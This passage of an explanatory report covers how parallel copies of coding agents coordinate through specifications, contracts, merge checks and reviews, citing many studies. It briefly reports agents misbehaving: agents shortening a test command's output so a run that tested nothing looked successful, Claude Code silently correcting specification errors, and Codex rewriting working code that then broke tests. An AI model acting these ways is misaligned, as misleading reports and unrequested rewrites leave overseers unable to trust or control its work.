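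A comment can help a copy only if the copy reads it before making its own choice. Four engineers who start at the same time have no comments to read, and each may settle on a format before the first comments appear.

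## How much does a shared specification prevent?

An orchestrator can settle a format before any copy starts by writing it into a specification that every copy receives. Programmers divided work this way long before language models existed, and they found that how well it works depends on what the specification covers and where they draw the boundaries between the parts.

### Hidden decisions and contracts

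Parnas's *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972) compares two ways of dividing a program that makes an index. The program rotates the words of each line and sorts the results, so "red fire engine" also appears as "fire engine red" and "engine red fire".

The obvious way to divide the program is to make each step a separate module: reading the lines, rotating them, sorting them and printing them. These modules all use the same tables in memory, so their programmers have to design the tables together before they can work separately. If they later change how the tables pack characters, they have to change every module.

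In Parnas's alternative, one module stores the lines, and the others access them only through its functions, such as one that returns a particular character. The programmers then need to agree on little more than the functions' names and inputs. Parnas argues that each module should hide a design decision from the others. In particular, a data structure belongs in the same module as all the code that reads or changes it.

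This helps parallel copies because they no longer have to agree on the choice. If only one copy's code uses the table, it doesn't matter which layout another copy would have chosen. A specification can also cover too much. Parnas's own alternative specified the order of the rotated lines, which he considered a design error because it unnecessarily ruled out some workable programs.

Names and inputs don't settle how a function behaves. Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, compares a function call to hiring a courier. The customer has to supply a package of at most 5 kilograms and pay 100 francs, and the courier has to deliver it within four hours. A software contract has three kinds of condition:

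- Precondition: what the calling code must ensure before the call, such as a package within the weight limit.
- Postcondition: what the function must ensure in return, such as delivery within four hours.
- Invariant: the kind of rule that the bulk price update broke. In a tree of linked records, for example, every child must point back to its parent.

Meyer makes either the caller or the function responsible for each condition, never both. If the caller must guarantee a valid address, the function doesn't check it again. Meyer wanted to remove redundant code, but this rule also guards against each copy leaving a check to the other. Under the "No Hidden Clauses" rule, a caller that meets the written conditions doesn't have to meet any others, so an unstated choice that another copy has to match is a hidden clause.

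Contracts are harder to rely on when several processes run at once. In Meyer's example, a caller checks that a queue has room, but another caller fills it before the first one adds its item.

### Taking detail out of a specification

Chacón Sartori's experiment, in which one copy of Claude Sonnet 4 preferred lists and the other preferred dictionaries, also measured how much a specification's detail matters. It used 51 Python classes from ClassEval, a benchmark of class-writing tasks. Each copy wrote every other method (a function that belongs to a class), and a program pasted their work together. For comparison, one copy without a planted preference wrote each class in full. The table shows the average share of tests passed.

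| What the copies knew about each method | One copy | Two copies |
|---|---|---|
| Full description with examples | 88.6% | 58.2% |
| Full description without examples | 77.8% | 43.0% |
| Short description | 66.0% | 36.5% |
| Name and inputs only | 55.8% | 24.6% |

A full description might include an instruction to add a position to "the job_listings list", which specifies the data structure. The short version is "Publish positions", so each copy chooses the structure itself.

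Going from names and inputs to the fullest description raised the pairs' score by about 34 points and the single copy's by about 33, and the gap stayed at around 30 to 35 points throughout. The added detail seems to have helped the copies write compatible methods as well as correct ones, though the halves were still far from fitting together completely. The pairs went from 44% of the single copy's score to 66% of it. This ratio is probably a better guide to compatibility than the gap in points, because a test that uses both halves passes only if the methods are both correct and compatible, and those two probabilities multiply.

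The gap also appeared with Claude Haiku 4.5, where it ranged from 25.5 to 38.8 points.

Part of the difference between the single copy and the pairs arose because only the single copy could see the class's constructor. A separate test on 50 tasks measured how much this contributed. These scores are averages over the four levels of detail.

| | Constructor visible | Constructor hidden |
|---|---|---|
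| One copy | 72.3% | 61.1% |
| Two copies | 56.6% | 41.2% |

Splitting the work lowered the score by about 16 points even when both copies could see the constructor. Hiding the constructor lowered a single copy's score by about 11 points. Together these two effects account for 27 of the 31 points between the best and worst conditions. The other four appear only when the work is split and the constructor is hidden.

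### A detector that finds conflicts but doesn't help to fix them

The conflict detector in the same study turns each half of a class into a syntax tree, an outline of the code's structure, and compares the two trees. If one half sets up "students" as a list and the other as a dictionary, the detector reports a conflict. It doesn't run tests or call a language model.

In the next table, a pair counts as failed if its combined class passes fewer than half of its tests. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that failed, and recall is the share of failed pairs that the detector flagged.

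| What the copies knew | Pairs that failed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full description with examples | 35% | 43.5% | 55.6% |
| Full description without examples | 55% | 69.6% | 57.1% |
| Short description | 69% | 82.1% | 65.7% |
| Name and inputs only | 84% | 96.7% | 67.4% |

The detector's precision rises as specifications get weaker, mostly because there are more failures to find. This qualifies Chacón Sartori's conclusion that the detector is most reliable where specifications are weakest. A detector that flagged pairs at random would have a precision equal to the failure rate, which is 84% in the bottom row. The real detector beat that by 8 to 15 points at every level. It misses differences in meaning, such as when both halves use dictionaries but label the entries differently.

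The recovery experiment tested whether a third agent could repair the damage. On 53 tasks, two copies wrote their halves from a minimal specification that gave only names and inputs, and a third agent merged the halves. The merging agent received either the same minimal specification or the full one, with or without the detector's report.

| Merging agent's specification | Without conflict report | With conflict report |
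|---|---|---|
| Name and inputs only | 52.7% | 52.7% |
| Full description | 88.9% | 82.3% |

With the full description, the merging agent matched the 88.3% scored by a single copy that wrote the class from the start. The reports did not help. In one task, a class for student records, the merging agent passed 14 of 31 tests with the minimal specification alone, 2 when it also had the report, and 30 with the full description. The agent can't use a report that the halves disagree about "students" to work out which half is right.

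### Is a full specification enough?

Chacón Sartori concludes that the full specification is sufficient for recovery. That holds for the merging agent, but this agent had the specification and both halves in one context. It could have ignored the halves and written the whole class itself, so it acted at least partly as a single writer. The single copy did write the whole class itself, and its score was almost the same. The parallel copies still finished 30 points behind when they had the full description themselves.

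Two ordinary copies would probably lose less than the remaining 30 points. When both copies could see the constructor, the gap at full detail fell to 17.6 points. The pairs also ran at a temperature of 0.7, while the single copy ran at zero, which made the pairs' choices more varied.

The opposing preferences matter more. Chacón Sartori argues that they can't explain the whole gap, because the gap persisted when both copies had the same constructor and were told to keep it. But the copies still had opposing preferences in that test, so those preferences could have caused all of the remaining gap. Testing two copies without planted preferences would settle this.

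The way the work was divided also made the task unusually hard. Two copies wrote alternate methods of one class, which breaks Parnas's rule about keeping a data structure and its code together. An orchestrator that followed the rule would give the whole class to one copy, and the choice between a list and a dictionary would not have to match any code outside the class.

Two details also make the study's lowest scores hard to interpret. Simply pasting the halves together scored 24.6% in the main experiment and 0% in the recovery test, although the copies worked from names and inputs in both. In the student-records example, the specification's function for adding a student takes a name, grade and major, but the copy's version takes an ID and a name. Some of these failures may therefore have come from copies that ignored the specification, or never received that part of it, rather than from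 their choice of data structure.

### A contract for two copies

Suppose a tool library wants a program that records loans and bills members for late returns. An orchestrator assigns loan recording to copy A and billing to copy B, and gives both copies this contract.

| Subject | Line in the contract | Mismatch it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Names | A writes "loans_for(member_id)" in loans.py, and B calls it. | B calls "get_loans", which doesn't exist. |
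| Types | A member ID is text, such as "0042". The function returns a list of loans. | B turns the ID into the number 42 and finds nobody. |
| Defaults | The list includes tools that members have already returned. | A lists only tools still on loan, so B never bills for a late return. |
| Units | Late rates and fees are in whole cents. | A stores a rate in euros, and B reads it as cents. |
| Errors | An unknown ID raises the error "UnknownMember". | A returns an empty list, and B sends a bill for zero. |
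| Invariant | A stored fee always matches the loan's current dates. Code that changes a date must then call B's "update_fee(loan_id)". | A adds a way to extend loans, and the old fee stays on the bill. |
| Ownership | Only A edits loans.py, and only B edits fees.py. A checks that IDs exist, and B doesn't. | The copies overwrite each other, or each leaves the check to the other. |
| Silence | If a choice isn't covered here and the other copy's code could depend on it, ask the orchestrator and wait for a new line. Otherwise, choose freely. | Each copy guesses, and the guesses differ. |

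Suppose the late fee is 50 cents a day and member 0042 returns a drill three days late. The member should owe 3 × 50 = 150 cents. If A stores the rate in euros, as 0.5, B calculates a fee of 1.5 cents. Both sets of tests would still pass, because A's check for a rate of 0.5 and B's use a rate of 50.

The contract leaves out how A stores the loans, because B only uses the function and can't be affected by the storage. It also doesn't settle whether the library charges for days when it is closed. Only B calculates fees, so the copies can't disagree about this. But B can still get it wrong, so the orchestrator has to ask the library.

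An incomplete contract can still help a lot. In the earlier example, two copies that agreed on each of ten independent choices with probability 0.82 agreed on all ten with probability 0.14. If a contract settles eight of the choices and both copies follow it, the probability rises to 0.82², or about 0.67.

However, copies don't always follow instructions. If each copy follows each of the eight lines with probability 0.99, and any lapse causes a mismatch, then two copies have sixteen chances to miss a line. The probability that everything matches falls to 0.99¹⁶ × 0.67, or about 0.57.

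### Contracts that software can check

Software can catch some of those lapses. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AECP*, built contracts into the harness, the program that runs the agents and their tools. The process has four steps:

1. A worker declares the functions and classes that its module will provide.
2. The harness creates stubs, placeholders with the right names and inputs that raise an error if the program runs them. Other workers can write code against the stubs immediately.
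3. When the worker submits its module, a checker compares the code with the contract and rejects any mismatch it can prove.
4. If the worker changes the contract, the harness finds the workers whose code uses the changed parts. They can't finish until they have read the new version.

To estimate how much rework could be prevented, the researchers first had a model label the records of a team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents that coordinated through ordinary messages. Based on these labels, an estimated 22.2% of the team's tokens went to rewriting code because agents had made incompatible decisions. The researchers checked 50 of the labelled events by hand and agreed with all 50 labels.

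AECP was then compared with three other arrangements on three benchmarks in which agents build a whole repository. Averaged over five models, AECP's teams passed about 52% of the hidden tests, teams in separate worktrees with a manager 48%, a single agent 47%, and teams with free messages 41%. All the teams had three workers and used the same plan for each task, so the differences between teams come from how the workers coordinated.

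These results are for the whole system, which also shares workers' findings about the code, so they can't be attributed to the contracts alone. AECP's teams used 46% more tokens than a single agent. Claude Opus 4.8 also gained little from AECP, scoring 70% with it and 71% as a single agent on one benchmark, and 68% with it and 65% as a single agent on another.

In the Opus 4.6 runs on one benchmark, the checker rejected 16% of submissions, so the workers often broke agreements they had recorded. But the checker only examines the code's structure, not its default values or behaviour. In the tool library, it would detect a missing "loans_for" function, but not one that left out tools that had been returned.

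Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTeam*, tested a system in which several agents draft designs, and another agent chooses one and turns it into a contract that lists file owners, interfaces and permitted dependencies. The full system passed 55% of tests on 24 tasks. Replacing the contract-based workflow with direct implementation lowered the pass rate by 5.3 percentage points, just short of statistical significance. On a separate benchmark that scores how closely a repository's structure matches a reference, the same change lowered the score by 3.9 points, which was clearly significant.

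Keeping the contract but never updating the interface descriptions after planning lowered the structure score by 2.1 points, so the updates have some value. Such a team evidently needs more than a contract. Turning off testing and repair hurt performance more than removing the contract did, and none of the system's 520 attempts at a larger set of tasks passed every test.

In Lin, Zhao and Shi (2026), *Contract-Coding*, agents generate the contract themselves from a vague request. The paper gives the assumption behind this kind of parallel work as a formula,

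P(R | I) ≈ P(C | I) × P(f₁ | C) × P(f₂ | C) × …,

where I is the request, C the contract, R the finished repository and f₁, f₂ and so on its files. Once the contract exists, each copy can write its file without seeing the others. This holds only if the contract includes everything that one file needs to know about another.

Contracts usually fall short of that, so the system also has an auditor. If a copy changes a function in a way that breaks the contract, it must either undo the change or formally amend the contract. The researchers tested the system on five small games and simulations. On the largest, which required integrating more than 25 interdependent files, the system succeeded in 47% of runs, compared with 30% for OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, and 63% for the commercial Gemini Studio. Lin and colleagues suggest that Gemini's long context let one model work with the whole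 project at once.

### Recording the choices that remain

A specification can determine what a program does without determining how its parts fit together. In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026), Claude Code built a coding agent from a 926-word specification, and that agent then built another from the same document. Both agents met the specification. But two programs can do that with entirely different internals, so half of one might not work with half of the other.

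So copies that share a program also need a place to record the choices they make. A decision log can be a simple list with entries such as "late fees stop at 2,000 cents", which other copies read before they make related choices. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) argues for putting such decisions into the specification itself. An agent that can't resolve a clause should cite it and ask for help, and the team should revise the specification before the code.

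A copy can raise an ambiguity in a shared specification only if it notices that it has a choice to make. In *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis* (2026), Codex and Claude Code received the same specification for a program that searches simulated detector data. They interpreted one ambiguous instruction differently, and neither mentioned the ambiguity or asked about it. Codex and Claude Code are different products, but two copies of one model could do the same.

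*Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes a method, SATISFIX, for exposing such choices. An agent first reports the choices it made, then lists the alternatives to each one and checks each choice against the requirements. The agent isn't asked which choices were mistakes, because it would probably approve them again for the same reasons. The method is meant for one agent's errors, but an orchestrator could ask each subagent for such a list and compare the lists before merging.

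A copy also has to receive recorded information when it needs it. In AECP, a worker can attach a finding to a file or function, for instance that a lookup returns nothing for an unknown user, and the harness shows it to any worker that opens that code. In the Opus 4.6 runs, workers received an average of 42 findings per task and, according to a model that read the records, used 36% of them. Some of the rest may have been irrelevant, but the figure suggests that a copy won't always use a decision delivered to it.

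### When the specification is wrong

A shared specification can also spread a mistake. If an orchestrator misreads a vague request and writes the misreading into the specification, every subagent will build on it.

Small errors in a specification cause a different problem, because copies may respond to them differently. The specification in the gravitational-wave study contained an invalid option, file numbers that were off by one, and the wrong format for a file header. Codex reported these mistakes, while Claude Code corrected them without saying so. An unreported correction is usually harmless when one agent does the whole job. But if one copy corrects the file numbers and another follows the specification, they will read different files.

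Trying out the specification first can reveal such errors. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) had agents write trial programs and tests from each draft specification. It then traced each failure to either the agent or the draft, corrected the draft and repeated the process until the specification was to blame for fewer than 5% of the failures in the generated tests. An orchestrator could do something similar on a small scale by having two copies write the connecting functions from a draft contract before it divides the real work.

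### When the specification is out of date

Many repositories already contain a shared specification: an instruction file, usually AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that coding agents read at the start of every session. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) found such instructions in 26.3% of 22,854 popular GitHub repositories. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that agents follow these files well but don't perform significantly better with them. Those agents worked alone. Parallel copies might benefit more, since a file that settles a convention helps them make the same choice, even when either option would work.

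Instruction files also go out of date. Developers add lines more often than they remove them, and *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse et al., 2026) cites a survey that found apparently outdated references in the instruction files of 23% of 356 repositories. Two rules in one file may also contradict each other. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) cites Anthropic's warning that Claude may then pick one arbitrarily. Two copies reading the same file could therefore follow different rules.

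Mehtiyev and colleagues studied the effects of three real outdated lines in 732 runs. In one project, the file still gave a test command for a folder that the developers had moved. Agents used the old command in 78 of 80 runs. The command ran no tests, but the agents often shortened its output in a way that made it look successful. In 19 of 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the first check of the agent's fix tested nothing.

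The agents nearly always fixed the bug in the end, and the bad line added only about two steps per run for Sonnet. But no agent corrected the file, so every later session would hit the same problem. If ten copies work in parallel, each may have to discover it separately.

An outdated rule about how to write code does more harm, because following it doesn't produce an error message. Mehtiyev and colleagues describe an experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues in which agents chose the better of two implementations 100% of the time when the written standard was right, 33% when there was no standard, and 0% when it was wrong. *Codified Context* (2026), a report from practice, describes at least two cases in which outdated documents led agents to write code that conflicted with recent changes. Its remedy is a script that warns the agent at the start of a session if the code has changed but the matching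 document hasn't.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, tested what agents do when they can see both an outdated instruction file and the newer code. They built 40 small Python projects in which the file asked for one convention and all the code used another. Claude Code and Codex followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs and usually followed the file anyway. Xu and Wu think this happens because developers train models to give instructions priority, and the model receives the file as an instruction but the code as tool output.

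Copies that all follow the same outdated file at least match each other, although their new code won't match the rest of the project. But in 20 of its 80 runs, Codex also rewrote working code to fit the file, and 17 of those rewrites broke the project's own tests. Each project had two Codex runs under identical conditions. In eight projects both runs rewrote the code, and in four only one did. If the two runs in any of those four projects had been parallel copies on one job, one would have been replacing the code that the other was building on.

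Adding one sentence to the user's instructions that gave existing code precedence over documentation largely solved the problem. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and the rewrites stopped.

Xu and Wu tested only cases where the document was older than the code. In a divided job, the same sentence could do harm, because an orchestrator may have just written the contract to replace an old convention, and a copy that always follows the code would ignore the change. The tool library's contract could avoid this by adding: "Version 1. Where this contract names a convention, it replaces the one in the code. Everywhere else, follow the code and report any conflict." The version number lets a copy check, before it finishes, whether anyone has revised the contract since it started.

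## How can mismatches be caught at merging, and when is one writer better?

A copy can see from a version number that the contract has changed, but a team has to combine the code to find out whether the copies followed it. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* sorts the conflicts that can then appear into three layers: the edits overlap, the merged code doesn't build, or it builds but behaves incorrectly. Teams check for them in that order because code has to merge before it can build, and build before tests can run.

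### Checks on the combined code

Suppose copies A and B have finished the tool library's loan and billing code, and Git has merged their branches cleanly.

| Step | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compile and type-check the merged code | Missing names, missing arguments, incompatible types | Wrong units, different defaults, broken invariants, neglected duties |
| Run every piece's tests | Changes that break behaviour another copy tested | Assumptions that each copy tested only against itself |
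| Run integration tests for each interface | Wrong units, defaults and errors in the cases tested | Sequences of actions that nobody thought to test |
| Merge one branch at a time | Nothing by itself, but it shows which branch triggered a failure | Whatever the tests miss |
| Have a reviewer read both changes | Mismatches visible in the text, including ones no test covers | Whatever the reviewer overlooks or misreads |

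A type checker compares the kind of value a function declares with the kind that other code passes to it. If A's function takes a member ID as text and B passes the number 42, the checker reports the mismatch without running the program. In Python, this works only if the copies declare their types and the team runs a separate checker. If the code declares every amount of money as a number, the checker accepts euros where B expects cents. A separate type for cents would fix this, but someone has to foresee the problem.

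Running both copies' tests on the merged code would expose the two deleted email checks, but not the clash between euros and cents, because each copy's tests use that copy's unit. As in STALE, the team should also run the same tests on each branch alone and make sure that neither copy has weakened a test.

An integration test runs both real pieces together and compares the result with an answer derived from the contract. In the tool library, the test sets the late fee through A's code, returns the drill three days late and checks that B's code bills 150 cents, so it fails if A stores the rate in euros.

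The orchestrator should have the interface tests ready before the copies write any code, because a model that has just written a wrong calculation tends to put the same wrong answer into its tests. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs that five models had written for short Python tasks. Tests that a model wrote after the faulty code detected 14% of the faults, while tests written independently of the code detected 25%. Both rates are low partly because the researchers left out faults that were easy to expose.

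Even good integration tests cover few of the ways changes can interact. *Detecção de Conflitos Semânticos com Testes Gerados por LLM* (2025), a paper on finding such interactions with model-written tests, gives an example in which two developers each add a step to a function that tidies text. The first developer's step collapses repeated spaces. The second developer's step runs later and deletes repeated words, which can leave two spaces where a word was. The merged function can output "HELLO" and "WORLD" with a double space between them, which the first step was meant to prevent. A test of the word-deleting step would catch this only if it also checked the spacing.

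Such tests can use the target in *RefFilter* (2025), which is that the merged program should keep the behaviour each branch introduced and any original behaviour that neither branch changed. Testing every sequence is impractical, since even a program with ten operations has 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 sequences of three. The team can concentrate on sequences that involve a shared invariant, such as the read, bulk update and second read that produced the stale price.

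Merging in small steps makes all these checks more informative. If 20 branches merge at once and a test fails, any of the 190 pairs of branches, or a larger group, could be responsible. If the team merges and tests one branch at a time, it knows which branch triggered the failure, although the mistake may be in a branch that merged earlier. Copies that are still working can also fetch the merged code and follow the choices already in it.

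Running a ten-minute test after each of 20 merges takes 200 minutes. A team can instead merge all 20 branches and, if a test fails, retry with half of them. Repeated halving finds the branch that triggers the failure in at most five more runs, provided that later branches don't hide the failure. Subramanian and colleagues found that using a repository's history also improves the choice of which checks to run first.

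A reviewer can notice mismatches that no test covers, such as a check that each copy assumed the other would do. Each change looks reasonable alone, so the reviewer needs to see both changes and the contract.

### Is another copy of the model a useful reviewer?

Another copy of the model that wrote the code may not help as a reviewer, because it will probably overlook the same kinds of errors. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that models tend to overrate the correctness of model-written code and underrate that of human-written code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer from the same model family as the writer needs an outside specification to check against, but notes that none of the studies it discusses had directly tested a plain writer-and-reviewer pair for shared failures.

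Cognition's experience is more encouraging. Yan reports that Devin Review, the company's reviewing agent, finds an average of two bugs in each pull request that Devin writes, about 58% of them severe. The review worked best when the two agents shared no context beforehand. Yan says this is because a fresh reviewer avoids context rot and questions instructions the writer simply accepted. Yan doesn't report how many bugs the reviewer missed or how many false alarms it raised.

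In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) measured how a fresh context affects a model's review of its own work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, Song planted five errors in each, and the same model then reviewed them.

| Review | Planted errors found | Reported problems that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| Same session, one review | 28.3% | 26.2% |
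| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% |

On a score that combines the two columns, a review in a fresh session was clearly better than a second review in the same session, but not significantly better than a single same-session review. Song first reported an advantage over both, but then excluded one set of same-session reviews because the records might not have been genuine model output. The data therefore support starting a new session for a second review, but it is unclear whether a first review needs one too.

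A follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), added reviewers from other developers. In the main comparison, a fresh Claude session found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 errors in common, so together they found 85, or 56.7%. Two fresh Claude sessions found 42.7%.

This doesn't show that the benefit came from using a different model. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, and chance could explain the difference, so GPT-5.4 may have been the stronger reviewer. The scoring may also have been unfair to Claude, because it partly matched keywords against Korean descriptions and most of Claude's reviews in that comparison were in English. On code alone, the fresh Claude session had the best combined score of any reviewer.

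Different models also miss many of the same errors. If Claude's and GPT-5.4's findings had been independent, the two models together would have found about 96 errors instead of 85. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are more alike when the models come from the same developer and when both are highly accurate. So a reviewer from another company may become a less independent check as models improve.

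A weak reviewer can do damage if it is allowed to rewrite the code. In an experiment by Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, two models reviewed drafts for 116 programming puzzles without running them. These are the shares of final programs that passed:

| Writer | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
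| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 gained from reviewing its own drafts, so review can help even when the writer and reviewer share weights. But when it reviewed Claude's drafts, it repaired 3 failing programs and broke 13 working ones. Claude's review of its own drafts repaired three and broke three, while raising the cost from $0.23 to $0.39 per task. Every reviewer had to return a complete program, which may have encouraged needless rewrites. In a safer design, the reviewer reports problems, the writer decides what to change, and the tests are run again.

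These experiments all tested reviews of single pieces of work, so they don't measure how well a copy spots a mismatch between two changes. That may be easier for a copy of the same model. If A stores euros and B reads cents, the contradiction is in the text, and a third copy can see it without better judgement than the other two. But when all the copies make the same mistake, there is no contradiction to see. Suppose the library doesn't charge for days when it is closed, but the contract never mentions this. If A, B and the reviewer all assume that every day counts, A's example bills will match B's code, and the reviewer will probably approve a program that overcharges members. An outside source, such as a bill that the library has worked out itself, would reveal the error.

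### What a proof checker settles

Mathematics offers a much stronger check on combined work. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents, all running the same internal model, solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow by proving that a fluid that starts at rest can reach unlimited speed in a finite time, even if the outside force is smooth. The work took about 88 hours, 2.7 million messages and 130 billion output tokens. GPT-6 Astra then spent another 17 hours writing the proof in Lean and verifying it.

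Lean is a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from definitions, accepted axioms and earlier results. Suppose one agent proves a result for all positive numbers and another applies it to zero. Lean requires a proof that zero is positive, and since none exists, it rejects the step. Each result's statement must therefore include every condition the result depends on. The kernel rejects any step that relies on an unstated assumption, whichever agent wrote it.

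But the kernel didn't coordinate the 10,000 agents during their search. According to OpenAI, the formal version came after the discovery, and the agents had shared their findings in messages. OpenAI also used its coding tool, Codex, to gather the most useful ideas from separate groups and pass them on.

A proof checker also can't tell whether the formal statement is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem:

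for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

This is false, though it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, but nobody could prove it.

A misstated theorem is more dangerous when it happens to be true. If a theorem begins "for every whole number that is both even and odd", any conclusion follows, because no such number exists. Lean will accept the proof, but the theorem is useless.

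Lean code can also prove less than a reader expects. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large collection of AI-written mathematics papers. By Xena's count, 290 of them have Lean code. For around 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary.

Checking the statement may be a large job. A formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions.

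Lean's reference manual recommends that someone write the statement in a trusted environment before judging a proof of it. A tool called comparator then confirms that the proof establishes the same statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes Lean's kernel, according to the tool's page on Reservoir, Lean's package directory. This guarantee assumes that the kernel has no bugs.

The check also doesn't cover arguments written in ordinary language. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, asked a chatbot to translate into Lean a faulty proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 it gives −1, while the original gives 1. The chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without saying so, and Lean accepted the result even though the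 written proof was still wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues found differences between the paper and the Lean proof in the Navier–Stokes work too. In one place, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the Lean proof needs five. They don't claim that the paper is wrong. The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but mathematicians who want to build on the paper's intermediate results still have to check those separately.

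Two correct definitions of the same mathematical object can be awkward to use together, so even correct mathematics needs some review before contributors can easily combine it. In Tau Ceti, an AI-built Lean library, AI reviewers use a human-written rubric to check each addition for coherence, reuse of existing work and compatibility with Lean's main library.

### The case for one writer

Most software has no complete formal statement to check against. Yan similarly wrote in an April 2026 post that large parallel projects such as the web browser and the C compiler had "a simple, verifiable success criterion" that most real software lacks. When quality depends on taste or on many small design decisions, Yan recommends that several agents contribute ideas while only one writes.

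In the ten months after Yan advised against multi-agent systems, models became better at using tools, recognising the limits of their context and summarising it for others. Use of Devin among Cognition's largest customers had grown about eightfold in six months, so planning and reviewing the agents' work became a bottleneck. But Yan still saw no meaningful adoption of swarms in which every agent writes.

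Besides review, Yan describes a "smart friend", a strong model that a cheaper writer can consult. Cognition had the writer send its whole context with broad questions, since a writer that doesn't understand a problem may leave out the important part. Results were disappointing with Cognition's own SWE-1.5 model, which didn't consult the stronger model at the right times, but the design worked when Claude and GPT models consulted each other.

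The "one writer" principle applies less strictly to bigger jobs. A manager Devin can split a feature that needs ten pull requests among child Devins and combine their results. Yan reports that managers at first gave overly detailed instructions about code they didn't know well and wrongly assumed that the children shared their knowledge. The children also didn't pass on discoveries that affected other children. Cognition then worked on each of these problems.

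Cognition sells Devin, and the post ends by inviting readers to try it. Yan admits to failures, which makes the account more credible, but does not compare one writer with several on the same tasks. The post is good evidence of what one company found workable, but it does little to show that other designs do worse.

Anthropic's guidance on coordination patterns also comes from a company that sells the tools, and it too contains no measurements. It recommends that most users start with an orchestrator and subagents, and add complexity only when they see where that design falls short. In practice this differs little from Yan's advice, although it sounds like the opposite. In Anthropic's description of Claude Code, the main agent writes the code and edits the files, while subagents search the codebase or investigate separate questions.

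Anthropic does recommend dividing the writing when the pieces are independent. Its example is moving a large codebase to a new framework, with one agent for each service. Each service has its own dependencies and tests, each agent gets to know its service over many steps, and a coordinator runs integration tests on the whole system at the end. Anthropic warns that agents working on one shared codebase may make incompatible changes. It also warns that a reviewing agent told only to check that the output is good will approve nearly anything, so a team has to define what the reviewer should look for.

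### Dividing, sequencing or keeping the work together

The most important factor is how tightly the pieces depend on each other. Writers building two services that exchange a few well-defined messages only need to agree on a short contract, while writers adding two features that change the same function need to agree on almost every line. With stronger checks, a team will find more of the remaining mismatches before users do.

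As a rough example, suppose one copy needs 60 minutes for a job. Two copies need 50 minutes: 10 for a contract, 30 for parallel work, and 10 for merging and testing. If a mismatch takes 30 minutes to repair and occurs with probability p, the expected time for two copies is 50 + 30p minutes, so dividing the job saves time only if p is below one third.

The calculation leaves out the extra tokens that subagents use and the mismatches that the checks miss, which could cause months of wrong bills. A team that cares more about cost than speed needs a better reason to divide the work.

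| Situation | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| The pieces are nearly independent, and each has strong tests | Divide the writing |
| The pieces meet at a few interfaces that a contract and tests can cover | Divide, write the interface tests first and merge one branch at a time |
| The pieces change the same code, or one depends on what another discovers, and the job is too long for one context | Work in sequence, and test the earlier copy's work again after each turn |
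| The job fits in one context, or its quality depends on choices that no test can check | Keep the writing with one copy, and use others to search and review |

Taking turns worked much better than working in parallel on ParallACT's contradictory tasks. But a later copy may undo an earlier copy's work, so taking turns makes little sense if one copy can comfortably do the whole job.

The report on small businesses belongs in the last row of the table. Several copies can collect employment figures in parallel, as long as each records the size limit its source uses. One copy should then choose the definition of a small business and write every passage that compares the figures.

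## When does a mismatch become a safety problem?

A mismatch becomes a safety problem when the combined work causes harm or removes a protection, even though each piece looked acceptable on its own. This is called unsafe integration. Some mismatches delete data or expose it to people who should never see it. Others are less serious. If a report on small businesses mixes two size limits, readers get a wrong percentage, but somebody can correct it.

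Safety engineers knew long before language models that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) makes this point, drawing on the work of the engineer Nancy Leveson. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a version of it for AI agents. Suppose one agent can look up customers' bank details and another can send messages outside the company. Neither can leak the details alone, but together they can. The proof shows that testing agents separately can't guarantee they are safe together, but it doesn't show how often combinations fail.

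### An illustration: the check that nobody makes

Suppose a company wants its customers to see their invoices online. An orchestrator assigns copy A the gateway, the program that receives every request from outside. It assigns copy B the service behind the gateway, which fetches the invoices. Customers may see only their own invoices, but neither copy's brief specifies which program enforces this.

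| | Copy A: gateway | Copy B: invoice service |
|---|---|---|
| What the code does | Confirms that the user has logged in, then passes on the request | Returns whichever invoice the request names |
| Unstated assumption | The service checks who owns the invoice | The gateway passes on only permitted requests |
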